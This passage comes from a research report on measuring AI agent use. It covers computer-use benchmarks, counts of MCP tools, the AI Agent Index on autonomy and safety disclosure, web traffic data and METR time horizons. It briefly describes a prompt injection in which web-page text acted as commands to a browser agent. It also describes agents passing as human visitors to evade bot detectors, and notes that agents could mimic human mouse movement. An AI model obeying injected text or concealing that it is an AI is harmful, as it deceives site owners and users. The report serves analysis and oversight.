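The multimodal share of downloads or of use would better reflect how people use these abilities. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, labels many of them by the kinds of data they handle and publishes download counts. But a download share would overstate multimodal use, because a team may download a model that reads images and send it only text. Only the company that runs a closed model can count how many requests include an image or a recording.

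### Operating software by reading the screen

The most important use of image input may be reading a computer screen. A program sends the model a screenshot, and the model outputs an action as text, such as a click at certain coordinates or a line to type. The program carries out the action and sends a new screenshot, repeating the cycle until the model signals that it has finished.

A model that takes in images and produces text can operate most software made for people. Otherwise, developers have to build a connection to each application, as Franzen (2026) explains in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, a report on the launch of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's examples for that model include filling in online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing programs. Early users of GPT-4's image input mostly asked about pictures. The table above lists both uses as "text, images".

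The usual test of this skill is OSWorld, released in 2024, when the best model completed about 12 per cent of the tasks. In July 2025 its maintainers released OSWorld-Verified, a rebuilt version that corrected more than 300 faults. According to gentic.news, it has 369 tasks on a working Ubuntu desktop, involving files, spreadsheets, creative programs and settings. The first two results below are from Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* and the others are from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the official results.

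| System | Listed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | May 2026 | 75.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | August 2026 | 90.2% |

Claude Fable 5's score comes from a single run in which it worked from the screen alone. Intelligence-Indeed's agent leads the full ranking, which also has columns for systems that receive a structured description of the screen or act by running code. The last two rows may therefore not measure quite the same skill.

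The comparison with people is uncertain because the usual human figure, 72.4 per cent, comes from the original 2024 study. People might do better on the corrected tasks, some of which may have been impossible before. Test conditions also affect scores greatly. Wizwand lists GPT-5.2 at 8.6 per cent, far below the 41.8 per cent of a Qwen model with only 9 billion parameters. The low score almost certainly reflects how the test was run, not what GPT-5.2 could do.

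Scores on OSWorld-Verified are near 90 per cent, which leaves little room to show progress. Developers have moved to the much harder OSWorld 2.0. Even with partial credit for unfinished tasks, Claude Fable 5 scores only 66.1 per cent on it. The table combines results from Steel.dev, which tracks AI agents' scores, and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*. Yutori's ranking includes a model that it sells.

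| System | With partial credit | Whole tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | not listed |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | not listed |

The choice between the two columns matters more than the choice of model. If each task has four independent parts and a model gets each part right 78 per cent of the time, it will score 78 per cent with partial credit but complete only 37 per cent of the tasks. The stricter score is the relevant one for an employer who wants to hand over a job without checking it, and on that score even the leading system fails more than half the time. The gap between the top two systems is also wider on the stricter score, at 13 points compared with 5 with partial credit.

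The ranking is uncertain because the developers ran the test differently. Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a subset that doesn't need the internet and simulated the time each step would take. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports 65.7 per cent under its own conditions, while Yutori lists 62.7. The same model's score can therefore differ by three points, which is about the size of several gaps in the table.

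OpenAI's comparison of its own two models is more informative because it used the same method for both. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. The newer model was nearly twice as fast, so accuracy alone would understate the improvement. Cost also varies. Simular's agent costs $15.70 per task, which would be cheap for a job that takes a person an hour but expensive if someone has to redo most of the tasks.

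Computer use is hard to observe outside such tests because an agent that clicks through a website leaves much the same trace as a human visitor. Tools built for agents are easier for researchers to count because their code is often public.

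## Counting the tools built for AI agents

Most public tools for AI agents follow one standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. This lets researchers search for the tools automatically, and several groups have counted them. The EU AI Act has no unit for measuring access to tools, and a good count could supply one. But the totals for 2026 range from about 19,000 servers to 1.3 million tools.

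### How a model calls a tool

A model can only request a tool call, and another program has to carry it out. MCP divides this work between a host, a client and a server. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) bases its definitions of these terms on the official documentation. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat or coding assistant. An MCP server is a program that wraps an outside service, such as a mailbox or a database, and offers one or more tools. It may run on the user's computer or on the internet. The client is the part of the host that handles the connection to one server.

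Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a colleague that a meeting has moved:

1. The client asks the Gmail server for its tools, with a request called tools/list. For each tool, the server returns a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema that lists the inputs the tool needs.
2. The host gives these specifications to the model together with the user's request.
3. The model picks a tool, such as send_gmail_message, and writes out the inputs: the recipient, the subject and the text.
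4. The client sends them to the server in a tools/call request, and the server sends the email.
5. The server returns a confirmation or an error. The host passes this to the model, which either calls another tool or answers the user.

According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, the July 2026 version lets the client keep a copy of the list for as long as the server allows, so the client does not have to repeat the first step every time.

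MCP does not require the host to ask the user before the fourth step. Majeed and colleagues examined 1,723 open-source host applications and found that 37.2 per cent wait for approval before running a tool, while 90.8 per cent keep some record of what happened. In most of these applications, the model can therefore use any tool the user has switched on, and the user can at best check afterwards.

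Without a shared standard, developers have to write a separate connection for each pair of application and service. Ten applications and 100 services could need 1,000 connections. With MCP, each application and each service implements the protocol once, for a total of 110 implementations.

A registry is a catalogue of servers. The official registry describes servers and where to get them but does not host their code, according to the Model Context Protocol page on the group that runs it. The registry accepts closed-source servers but not private ones, such as those on a company's internal network, according to the protocol's documentation. Companies and volunteers run many independent marketplaces, which often list the same servers.

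### What Stein counted

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) is the most detailed study of what these tools do. It covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Merlin Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the study was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England.

Stein searched GitHub, the main site where programmers publish code, for projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star (a kind of user bookmark). Stein then added servers from Smithery, a large marketplace. After removing duplicates and projects without stars from the 73,338 candidates, Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard those that were not servers. A server also had to describe its tools clearly in its documentation.

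The same model sorted the tools into three types, using categories from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Perception tools read or retrieve data, reasoning tools analyse it or make plans, and action tools change something outside the model. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 items without seeing the model's answers. Their choice of type matched the model's 81 per cent of the time.

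To estimate use, Stein took monthly downloads from NPM and PyPI, the sites from which programmers install JavaScript and Python software. Only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, had download figures. These figures don't show which tools on a server an agent called, so Stein counted each download as one use of every tool on it. For any month, the share of action tools is therefore

action share = Σ (dₛ × aₛ) / Σ (dₛ × nₛ)

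where dₛ is the number of downloads of server s, aₛ is its number of action tools, nₛ is its total number of tools, and the sums run over all servers with download figures.

| Type | Example | Share of published tools | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | search for event tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | work through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | send cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

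The usage figures cover the whole period but mostly reflect its last months, when downloads were highest. The action share rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. (The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, gives the starting figure as 24 per cent.) Among servers from registered companies, the share rose from 21 to 71 per cent.

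Tools for specific software, such as calendars, drove the increase at first. Later, most of it came from tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Stein calls these tools general-purpose because they give access to an open environment instead of a single service. Their share of downloads rose from 41 to 50 per cent while their share of published servers stayed at about 21 per cent, so the change was in which servers people installed. About 94 per cent of general-purpose downloads involved tools that can act, so agents are increasingly able to act in open environments, where it is hardest to restrict what they do.

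### Software work and high-stakes tasks

Stein matched each tool to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The database lists 18,796 tasks, too many for the model to read at once, so the model chose one of 12 broad fields, then a group of tasks within it, and finally a single task. Software and other IT work accounted for 67 per cent of published tools and 90 per cent of server downloads. Business, finance and customer service came second, with 18 per cent of tools but 5 per cent of downloads.

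The figure for downloads probably overstates software's share, because programmers are the most likely to install a server from NPM or PyPI. On Smithery, which also records the use of remotely hosted servers, software's share was still about 80 per cent.

O*NET also surveys workers about how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation. Stein used the answers, scored from 0 to 100, to rate the stakes of each occupation, and counted scores above 75 as high. Most action tools belong to medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Finance is the main exception, with more tools for accountants, financial managers and similar high-stakes occupations than the overall pattern would predict. But that pattern is very weak, because stakes explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in the number of tools per occupation.

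The rating also applies to a whole job, but a tool may do only an easy part of it. For example, the medical tools Stein found could process images but not authorise prescriptions. A better measure would rate each action by the damage it could do and whether anyone could reverse it. Stein recommends something similar for future work.

Stein found that the number of servers that can make payments grew 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of the new ones handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer is hard to undo. The number of tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same 13 months, from 4,888 to about 177,000, so payments seem to have kept pace with the rest. The figures are evidence that many payment servers now exist, but they do not measure how much money agents have moved.

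### How firm the shift to action is

The weighting could exaggerate the rise in action tools. If 100 people installed a browser server with 20 action tools and 5 perception tools, and 500 people installed a search server with one perception tool, Stein's method would attribute 2,000 of 3,000 uses, or 67 per cent, to action tools, although five out of six people installed a server that can only read. Browser and computer-control servers tend to offer separate tools for actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling, so their popularity could make the action share overstate the change in agents' behaviour.

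Use is also highly concentrated. On NPM, 13 servers received 79 per cent of all downloads, and on PyPI another 13 received 43 per cent. The overall share could move by several percentage points if Claude misjudged the tools of one very popular server, or if one company released a successful browser tool. The starting figure is particularly uncertain because it describes the month MCP came out, when there were few servers to download.

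Finally, "action" is a broad category. It includes editing a file and running code in an isolated test environment, which coding assistants do constantly. The action share could therefore rise even if agents are doing mostly harmless work.

Even so, the direction of the change is credible. It appears in the company-built servers as well as in the whole set, and a rise from 27 to 65 per cent is too large to come from labelling errors alone, given 81 per cent agreement. The exact percentages are much less reliable. Developers could make future estimates easier by using MCP's optional annotations, which mark a tool as read-only or destructive. But in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) found that 58.8 per cent of tools in a random sample of servers from the official registry had no annotations.

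### Other counts

Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, counted GitHub repositories, the folders in which developers keep projects. In June 2026 they searched for 24 variants of terms such as "mcp server" and got 325,580 results, which covered 148,919 different repositories. To exclude empty, inactive and trivial repositories, they kept only those with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 recorded changes, which left 33,319.

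The number of new repositories rose from 1,163 in February 2025 to 2,144 in April, then varied between about 1,200 and 1,800 a month for the rest of the year. It rose again from January 2026 and peaked at 4,026 in March. The later fall of about 15 per cent a month is at least partly an artefact, because a repository created in May had only a few weeks to collect stars or changes before the researchers searched in June. The peak is therefore not good evidence that interest in MCP began to decline in March.

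Some of the second wave may also have little to do with demand. Repositories about compliance with the EU AI Act rose from 3 before 2026 to 307 afterwards, and a single account contributed 295 apparently template-generated repositories to the dataset. If these are largely the compliance repositories, that account created almost the entire category.

Afsar recorded every server in the official registry on two dates in 2026:

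| Where the server runs | 14 July | 22 August | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own machine only | 8,340 | 10,530 | 26% |
| Remotely only | 7,057 | 12,004 | 70% |
| Either | 852 | 1,224 | 44% |
| Not declared | 299 | 377 | 26% |
| Total | 16,548 | 24,135 | 46% |

Remotely hosted servers overtook local ones in these 39 days. Afsar cautions that two dates don't establish a trend. Part of the growth probably also reflects the registry's own popularity. Stein left the registry out of the study because in February 2026 it was roughly a tenth the size of Smithery, and a developer who registers an existing server adds to the registry without adding anything new for agents to use.

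The largest count comes from Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*. They collected 368,754 valid listings from 17 marketplaces, covering 124,267 different projects. They searched the source code, rather than the documentation, for the patterns programmers use to define tools. They found 1,328,233 tool specifications in the seven most common programming languages.

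### Why the totals differ

| Count | Date (2026) | Unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | February | servers with clearly documented tools | 19,388 |
| Afsar | August | servers in the official registry | 24,135 |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | June | non-trivial GitHub repositories that involve MCP | 33,319 |
| Tang and colleagues | not given | different projects with public code | 124,267 |
| Stein | February | tools | 177,436 |
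| Tang and colleagues | not given | tools | 1,328,233 |

The two tool counts differ by a factor of 7.5. Tang and colleagues extracted tools from 110,482 projects, 5.7 times as many as Stein, and found an average of 12 tools in each, compared with Stein's 9. Most of the gap comes from the number of projects each study included. Stein excluded projects with no stars or poor documentation, and stopped collecting earlier. Searching the code also finds tools that developers never documented.

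Duplicates inflate the totals in two ways. First, the same project can be listed more than once. The average project in Tang and colleagues' collection appears in three listings, which is easy to correct by comparing code addresses. Second, different programs can do the same thing, which is harder to recognise. Tang and colleagues used language models to group 953,172 tools into 58,915 capabilities, an average of 16 tools for each. They found that 98.5 per cent of the tools had at least one alternative, and that 18 tools send an email through Gmail. Afsar compared the wording of tool descriptions in a much smaller sample and found no near-duplicates between different servers. Both results can be true, because developers can describe the same function in different words.

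The number of distinct capabilities is more informative for forecasters than the number of tools, because another tool for sending email adds almost nothing to what an agent can do. But the number of capabilities depends on how finely the researchers divide functions. In a check of 200 tools, 87 per cent belonged in the group assigned to them, and 85 per cent of pairs from the same group did comparable things. Growth between counts would mean little unless the method stayed the same.

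The results also depend on how tools are categorised. Tang and colleagues classify only 15 per cent of tools as software development and conclude that MCP has spread beyond it, whereas Stein puts 67 per cent in software and IT. Stein's category includes the maintenance of all kinds of computer systems, while Tang and colleagues have separate categories for infrastructure, data, security, the web and AI. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how broadly they define software development.

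Many listed servers do not work. Afsar drew 400 at random from the 7,258 active servers in the registry that run locally and come from NPM, and tried to start each one once, without supplying credentials or making repairs. Of these, 48.8 per cent responded properly, 13.3 per cent needed credentials, and 37.5 per cent failed to start. The margin of error on the last figure is about five percentage points. Some of the servers that failed might have started on a second attempt. The test also relied on an opening exchange that the maintainers removed from the protocol on 28 July, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog. A server written only for the new version could therefore have failed the test, though few developers are likely to have published one within a month.

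Remote servers may be even less stable. Afsar cites an audit of servers on the public internet, 41.6 per cent of which disappeared within three days. A registry that adds 195 servers a day can therefore grow quickly while many of its older entries stop working.

All these totals leave out private tools. A bank's internal server for approving loans would not appear in any of them, though it might matter more than thousands of public ones. Stein therefore treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do. Tang and colleagues also leave out closed-source servers, including remote ones with no public code, and Afsar's figures suggest that remote hosting is becoming more common.

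### From supply to use

The number of tools available is a poor measure of how often agents use them. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) looked for public projects whose configuration files tell an agent to connect to particular servers. Among 78,302 candidate servers, they could match only 5,138 pairs of a project and a server. Even if every pair involved a different server, fewer than 7 per cent of the servers would have had a known user. Most configuration files are private, so the true share is surely higher. Tounoussi and colleagues also point out that a project can configure a server without ever running it.

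Downloads are a closer measure of use than the number of tools. In Stein's data, they rose from 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, doubling about every 1.7 months, compared with every 2.5 months for the number of tools. But a downloaded tool may be called thousands of times or never. A developer who sets up a new virtual machine every day downloads the same server each time, while someone who connects a remote server to a chat assistant downloads nothing. As developers move to remote hosting, downloads could level off while use keeps growing.

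The companies that run models can count tool calls, but few publish figures. Stein cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, showing that tool calling accounted for about 15 per cent of all tokens on the service by late 2025. Tracking this share over time would measure use better than any count of servers, although one service's customers may not be typical.

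Much of the early growth also reflects the adoption of MCP as a standard. Developers were connecting models to tools before November 2024, using code written for each application, and the counts exclude those connections. When a company replaces one of them with an MCP server, the count rises even though the agent can do nothing new. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a study of 116 official servers, 89 per cent of which relied at least partly on an interface that already existed for ordinary programs. Because the counts started near zero, their growth would have looked dramatic even if total tool use had risen slowly. If a rival standard replaced MCP, the counts would collapse even if agents kept all their abilities.

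AI has made servers much faster to write. Stein looked for traces of coding assistants in each project's history and found them in 6 per cent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026. The true shares are probably higher, because the method misses code copied from a chat window. Writing a server used to take a programmer several hours or days, so publishing one showed that the programmer thought the tool was worth that work. Now that an agent can write one in minutes, the same number of servers is weaker evidence that anyone wants them.

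Better coding could eventually reduce the number of listed tools. An agent that can write and run code may connect to a service through a short, disposable program instead of a listed tool. General-purpose tools have a similar effect, since one browser tool can replace separate servers for hundreds of websites. In Stein's data, such tools make up 14 per cent of the total but 45 per cent of use. A fall in the number of new tools could therefore mean either that agents are becoming less useful or that they have become capable enough not to need them.

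Public tools can still give early warning of particular uses. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024, about four months before Anthropic added a calendar connection to its assistant and eight months before OpenAI did. Stein describes a similar sequence for cryptocurrency wallets. These are selected examples, and nobody has checked how many other early servers led to nothing. But the first working server can help a regulator find out whether agents can already trade shares or file tax returns, regardless of how many tools exist.

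Stein expects the method to stop being useful if agents build their own tools as they need them. For general-purpose tools, Stein suggests tracking published "skills", which are written instructions for using a set of tools to do a specific job. A skill for preparing a tax return would show what someone wants an agent to do with a browser, which the browser tool alone does not.

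## The AI Agent Index: autonomy, web access and safety disclosure

The AI Agent Index, a database that researchers at several universities maintain, gives some information on how freely individual agents use tools and whether anyone has tested those agents for safety, which a count of public tools doesn't show. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025.

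### Selecting and describing the agents

To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a broad goal, be able to change things on a computer as well as read them, and adapt to loosely specified tasks. It also had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming skills, which excluded assistants that only write code. Finally, it needed one sign of likely impact: at least 10,000 web searches, at least 20,000 GitHub stars, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer in a recognised group of leading AI companies, such as the signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

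The researchers chose 30 of the 95 candidates that AI models with web search had suggested. Twelve are chat applications, such as Claude Code, and five are browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet. The other 13 are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, on which companies build their own agents.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, covering the product, developer, technical design, autonomy, interaction with websites and other software, and safety. Each researcher filled in the same fields for all 30 agents, which helps keep the entries comparable. At least one other researcher reviewed each entry, and they settled disagreements in 37 of the 1,350 fields through discussion.

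The annotators relied on public information and didn't test the agents' behaviour, so the index mostly records what developers disclose. Developers had four weeks to correct the drafts, but only 23 per cent replied, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The index may therefore still contain errors that only an insider would notice.

### Five levels of autonomy

The index takes its autonomy scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Each level corresponds to a role for the user. The table applies the scale to a request for research on the economic effects of generative AI. The first two product examples come from that paper and the others from the index.

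| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | suggests searches and summarises pages while the user leads the research | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | drafts a plan, shares the work and lets the user take over at any time | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | leads the work but asks for the user's preferences and expertise | "deep research" modes of chat assistants, at their least autonomous |
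| L4 | Approver | works alone unless it gets stuck or needs permission | ChatGPT Agent at its most autonomous, which asks before a purchase |
| L5 | Observer | works alone while the user can only watch | a HubSpot Breeze agent that starts when a database changes |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background has more autonomy than a much more capable agent that must ask before every step. A developer can lower an agent's autonomy level by adding a confirmation button, without changing the model. The levels are therefore poor evidence of how capable agents are, although developers presumably remove such checks more readily when an agent rarely makes mistakes.

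Other researchers have started to use the scale. For example, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to sort companies' internal agents by risk. But competing scales exist, and they can be confusing because the same label can mean different things. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale that calls the AI the "consultant" at level 2, while Feng and colleagues call the user the consultant at level 3.

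Staufer and colleagues place browser agents at autonomy levels L4 to L5. Once a user has sent Comet a query, for example, they cannot easily steer it until it finishes. Enterprise platforms are at L1 to L2 while a company designs an agent, but the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5, triggered by an event such as a new email. The AI Agent Index website puts chat agents at L1 to L3. That range fits ordinary conversations with Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT, but the entries for Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, both in the chat category, go up to L4.

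Such wide ranges show what a product permits, not how people use it. If most users of Claude Code approved every command, it would be much less autonomous than its top rating suggests. Forecasters would learn more from the share of tasks that people complete at each level, but only the developers can measure that.

The website also describes autonomy as rising along with the number of releases. The index can't establish this, because it rated autonomy at only one date and the previous edition didn't rate it at all. The evidence on releases is weak too. Developers released or made major agentic updates to 24 of the 30 agents in 2024 or 2025, but the index selected products that were prominent at the end of 2025. This excludes agents that had already failed or lost their users, and most software still on sale has had a recent update.

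### What developers disclose about safety

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety and evaluation, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries, or 56 per cent. The share with no public information was 66 per cent for enterprise agents, 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while Manus and Moonshot's agent each had information in one.

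One of the eight fields behind these scores lists known incidents and vulnerabilities, so an agent with none apparently counts as less transparent than one with a published security flaw. Only eight agents had a known incident or reported concern. Even if that field is empty for all the other 22, 54 per cent of the entries in the remaining seven fields are still empty.

The AI Agent Index's best-known finding is that developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with what its website calls "frontier levels of autonomy": ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high. Claude Code's entry refers to a section on agentic misuse in the report on an underlying model, Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use isn't one of the 30 listed agents, and one passage of the paper describes only that system and ChatGPT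 Agent as having their own reports.

Staufer and colleagues want evaluations of whole agents because dangerous behaviour can come from an agent's tools, memory and permissions as well as from its model. In Comet, for example, security researchers found that text on a malicious web page could act as commands to the agent, an attack called prompt injection. A test of the model in conversation could easily miss this. However, nearly all the agents use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose developers publish extensive test results. An agent without its own report may still benefit from that work, and its developer may have run tests that it never published.

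The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* says safety disclosure is "dangerously lagging" behind what developers share about their agents' abilities. The gap is clear for descriptions of features but smaller for test results. Developers have published capability benchmarks for nine of the 30 agents and internal safety results for five, so most of the agents have neither.

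### Why the two editions do not form a trend

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of the first edition, which covered agents available at the end of 2024.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 67 | 30 |
| From academic groups | 18 | 0 |
| Fields per agent | 33 | 45 |
| Developers who replied | 36% | 23% |
| Published safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
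| Published internal safety results | 5 (7.5%) | 5 (17%) |

The number of agents with internal safety results is the same in both editions, and the percentage more than doubled in a year only because the second edition covers fewer agents. Dropping academic projects also raises the share of agents with a safety policy, since university groups seldom publish one. If all 13 policies in the first edition came from its 49 company-made agents, 27 per cent of those agents already had one.

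The new selection rules probably explain much of the rest. The second edition favours large companies, and an agent can meet its impact criterion if the developer has signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories are more likely than other companies to have a safety framework, so the rule partly selects for the outcome that a comparison of the two editions would measure.

The definition of an agent also changed. Casper and colleagues left IBM's watsonx out of the first edition because it was no more agentic than ordinary ChatGPT, but the second edition includes watsonx Orchestrate. The second edition also excludes agents that only write code, although 50 of the first edition's 67 systems specialised in software engineering or computer use.

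Only nine fields stayed the same between the editions. The researchers added 16, derived another 16 from older ones and deleted eight. To measure a trend, they would have to apply the same rules and definitions to both years.

### How websites recognise agents

Some agents open web pages in a browser on the developer's servers, as ChatGPT Agent does. Others work on the user's own computer, through a browser extension or an AI browser, as *FP-Agent* (2026) explains. A website can try to identify them in three ways:

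1. Each request carries a User-Agent string, a line of text that names the software. Any program can send any string, so this works only for honest visitors.
2. The site can compare the visitor's internet address with a list that the developer publishes.
3. The developer can sign each request with a secret key. The site then checks the signature against a matching public key, which shows who sent the request.

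Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents have both stable User-Agent strings and published IP addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests. Six use strings like those of the Chrome browser and connect from home or local IP addresses, so their traffic looks like a person's. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI.

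Websites can block agents they recognise, which gives developers a reason not to identify them. Site owners can also list unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt, but obeying it is voluntary. Perplexity argues that the file shouldn't bind an assistant that fetches a page for its user, since a human assistant could do the same. However, site owners can't verify that such a user exists. Amazon has threatened legal action over the failure of Perplexity's Comet browser to identify itself.

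When a visitor doesn't identify itself, a website has to judge it by its behaviour. Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects web traffic, combines several detection methods into a score for each visitor, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026). Many detectors classify visitors only as humans or bots. In a controlled test, *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that two such detectors classified 34.5 and 39.1 per cent of AI agents as human. Adding a separate category for agents removed the errors in all 30 runs, and two measurements, the rate of mouse events and the variation in click length, were enough to detect every agent. These laboratory results may not last, because a developer could program an agent to move the mouse more like a person.

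### Web traffic as a time series

Unlike the index, Cloudflare's traffic data form a continuous series. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that more than 20 per cent of the web uses Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* charts web page requests by type of visitor and AI crawling by purpose.

AI bots made an average of 4.2 per cent of page requests in 2025, according to Belson in *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*. The share ranged from 2.4 per cent in April to 6.4 per cent in June. These figures exclude Googlebot, which made another 4.5 per cent of requests and collects pages for both search and AI training. Most of the AI bots were also gathering training data, so the total is a poor measure of agent activity.

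A closer measure is what Cloudflare calls "user action" crawling, in which a bot visits a page because someone has asked a chatbot a question. Belson gives two figures for its growth between January and early December 2025, more than 15-fold and more than 21-fold, implying a doubling time of 2.5 to 2.8 months. The series mostly tracks ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for ChatGPT, so it measures reading on a user's behalf better than it measures agents that fill in forms or buy things.

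Later figures also show fast growth. Cloudflare's daily requests from AI agents rose by more than 1,700 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *Cloudflare reporta más tráfico de agentes IA que de humanos* (2026). That is an 18-fold increase, or a doubling every 2.9 months. The security firm HUMAN Security reported growth of 7,851 per cent for agents that click links and fill in forms (Fortune, 2026). But *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* notes that such agents were still a tiny percentage of the total. Growth from such a small base is a poor guide to growth in later years.

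The most widely reported number is the least useful. In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive announced that bots had overtaken people, with 57.4 per cent of traffic. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) attributed all of it to AI agents, although the figure covers every kind of automated visitor. It wasn't new for web pages either, as Belson's figures show:

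| Date | People | Automated visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about 43% | about 57% |
| 2 December 2025 | 47% | 53% |
| Early June 2026 | 42.6% | 57.4% |

The automated share of page requests was almost the same in June 2026 as at the start of 2025, if Cloudflare counted the same way throughout. Weiss and colleagues report that 52 per cent of crawler requests in June 2026 were for AI training and more than 36 per cent came from crawlers with mixed purposes, which leaves at most 12 per cent for everything else, including pages fetched for users.

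The series also misses agents that look like people. If the error rates from the laboratory test held on the open web, the true number of agent visits would be 1.5 to 1.6 times the number that detectors attribute to machines. Page request counts also exclude agents that get their data through MCP servers or other direct connections. As agents move into users' own browsers, the series could miss more of them, and the measured share could fall while actual use rose. Wider use of signed requests would raise the measured share by identifying agents that Cloudflare now counts as people, even if their activity stayed the same.

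## How long a task AI can complete: tests and workplace records

Tool counts and web traffic measure how active agents are, but not whether they finish the work people give them. The nonprofit METR tests this and reports how long a task each model can complete. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have begun to publish success rates for the agents their own researchers use. Estimates based on tests suggest that the best models succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a person several hours. One analysis of the workplace records puts the equivalent task length at 9 to 16 minutes.

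### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the 50 per cent time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which a model has an even chance of success. The horizon describes how hard a task the model can handle rather than how long the model takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

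The procedure has three steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded.
2. An agent built on the model attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and people review any success that looks like cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each task length, and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 per cent.

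The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are then (h / t)^b.

Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The odds fall by a factor of 16 as the length rises by a factor of 16, so the exponent b is 1. The odds are even at 60 minutes, which is the 50 per cent horizon, h. The 80 per cent horizon is h / 4^(1/b), or 15 minutes.

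For real models the two horizons are also far apart. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR first estimated GPT-5's horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 per cent success and 25 minutes for 80 per cent. These figures imply a b of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete about 27 per cent of eight-hour tasks and reach 99 per cent success only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because estimating them would require many more short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

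A model that succeeds half the time on average can have very different chances on individual tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it reliably completed could therefore use it for some work that takes people much longer than its 80 per cent horizon.

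### The record since GPT-3.5

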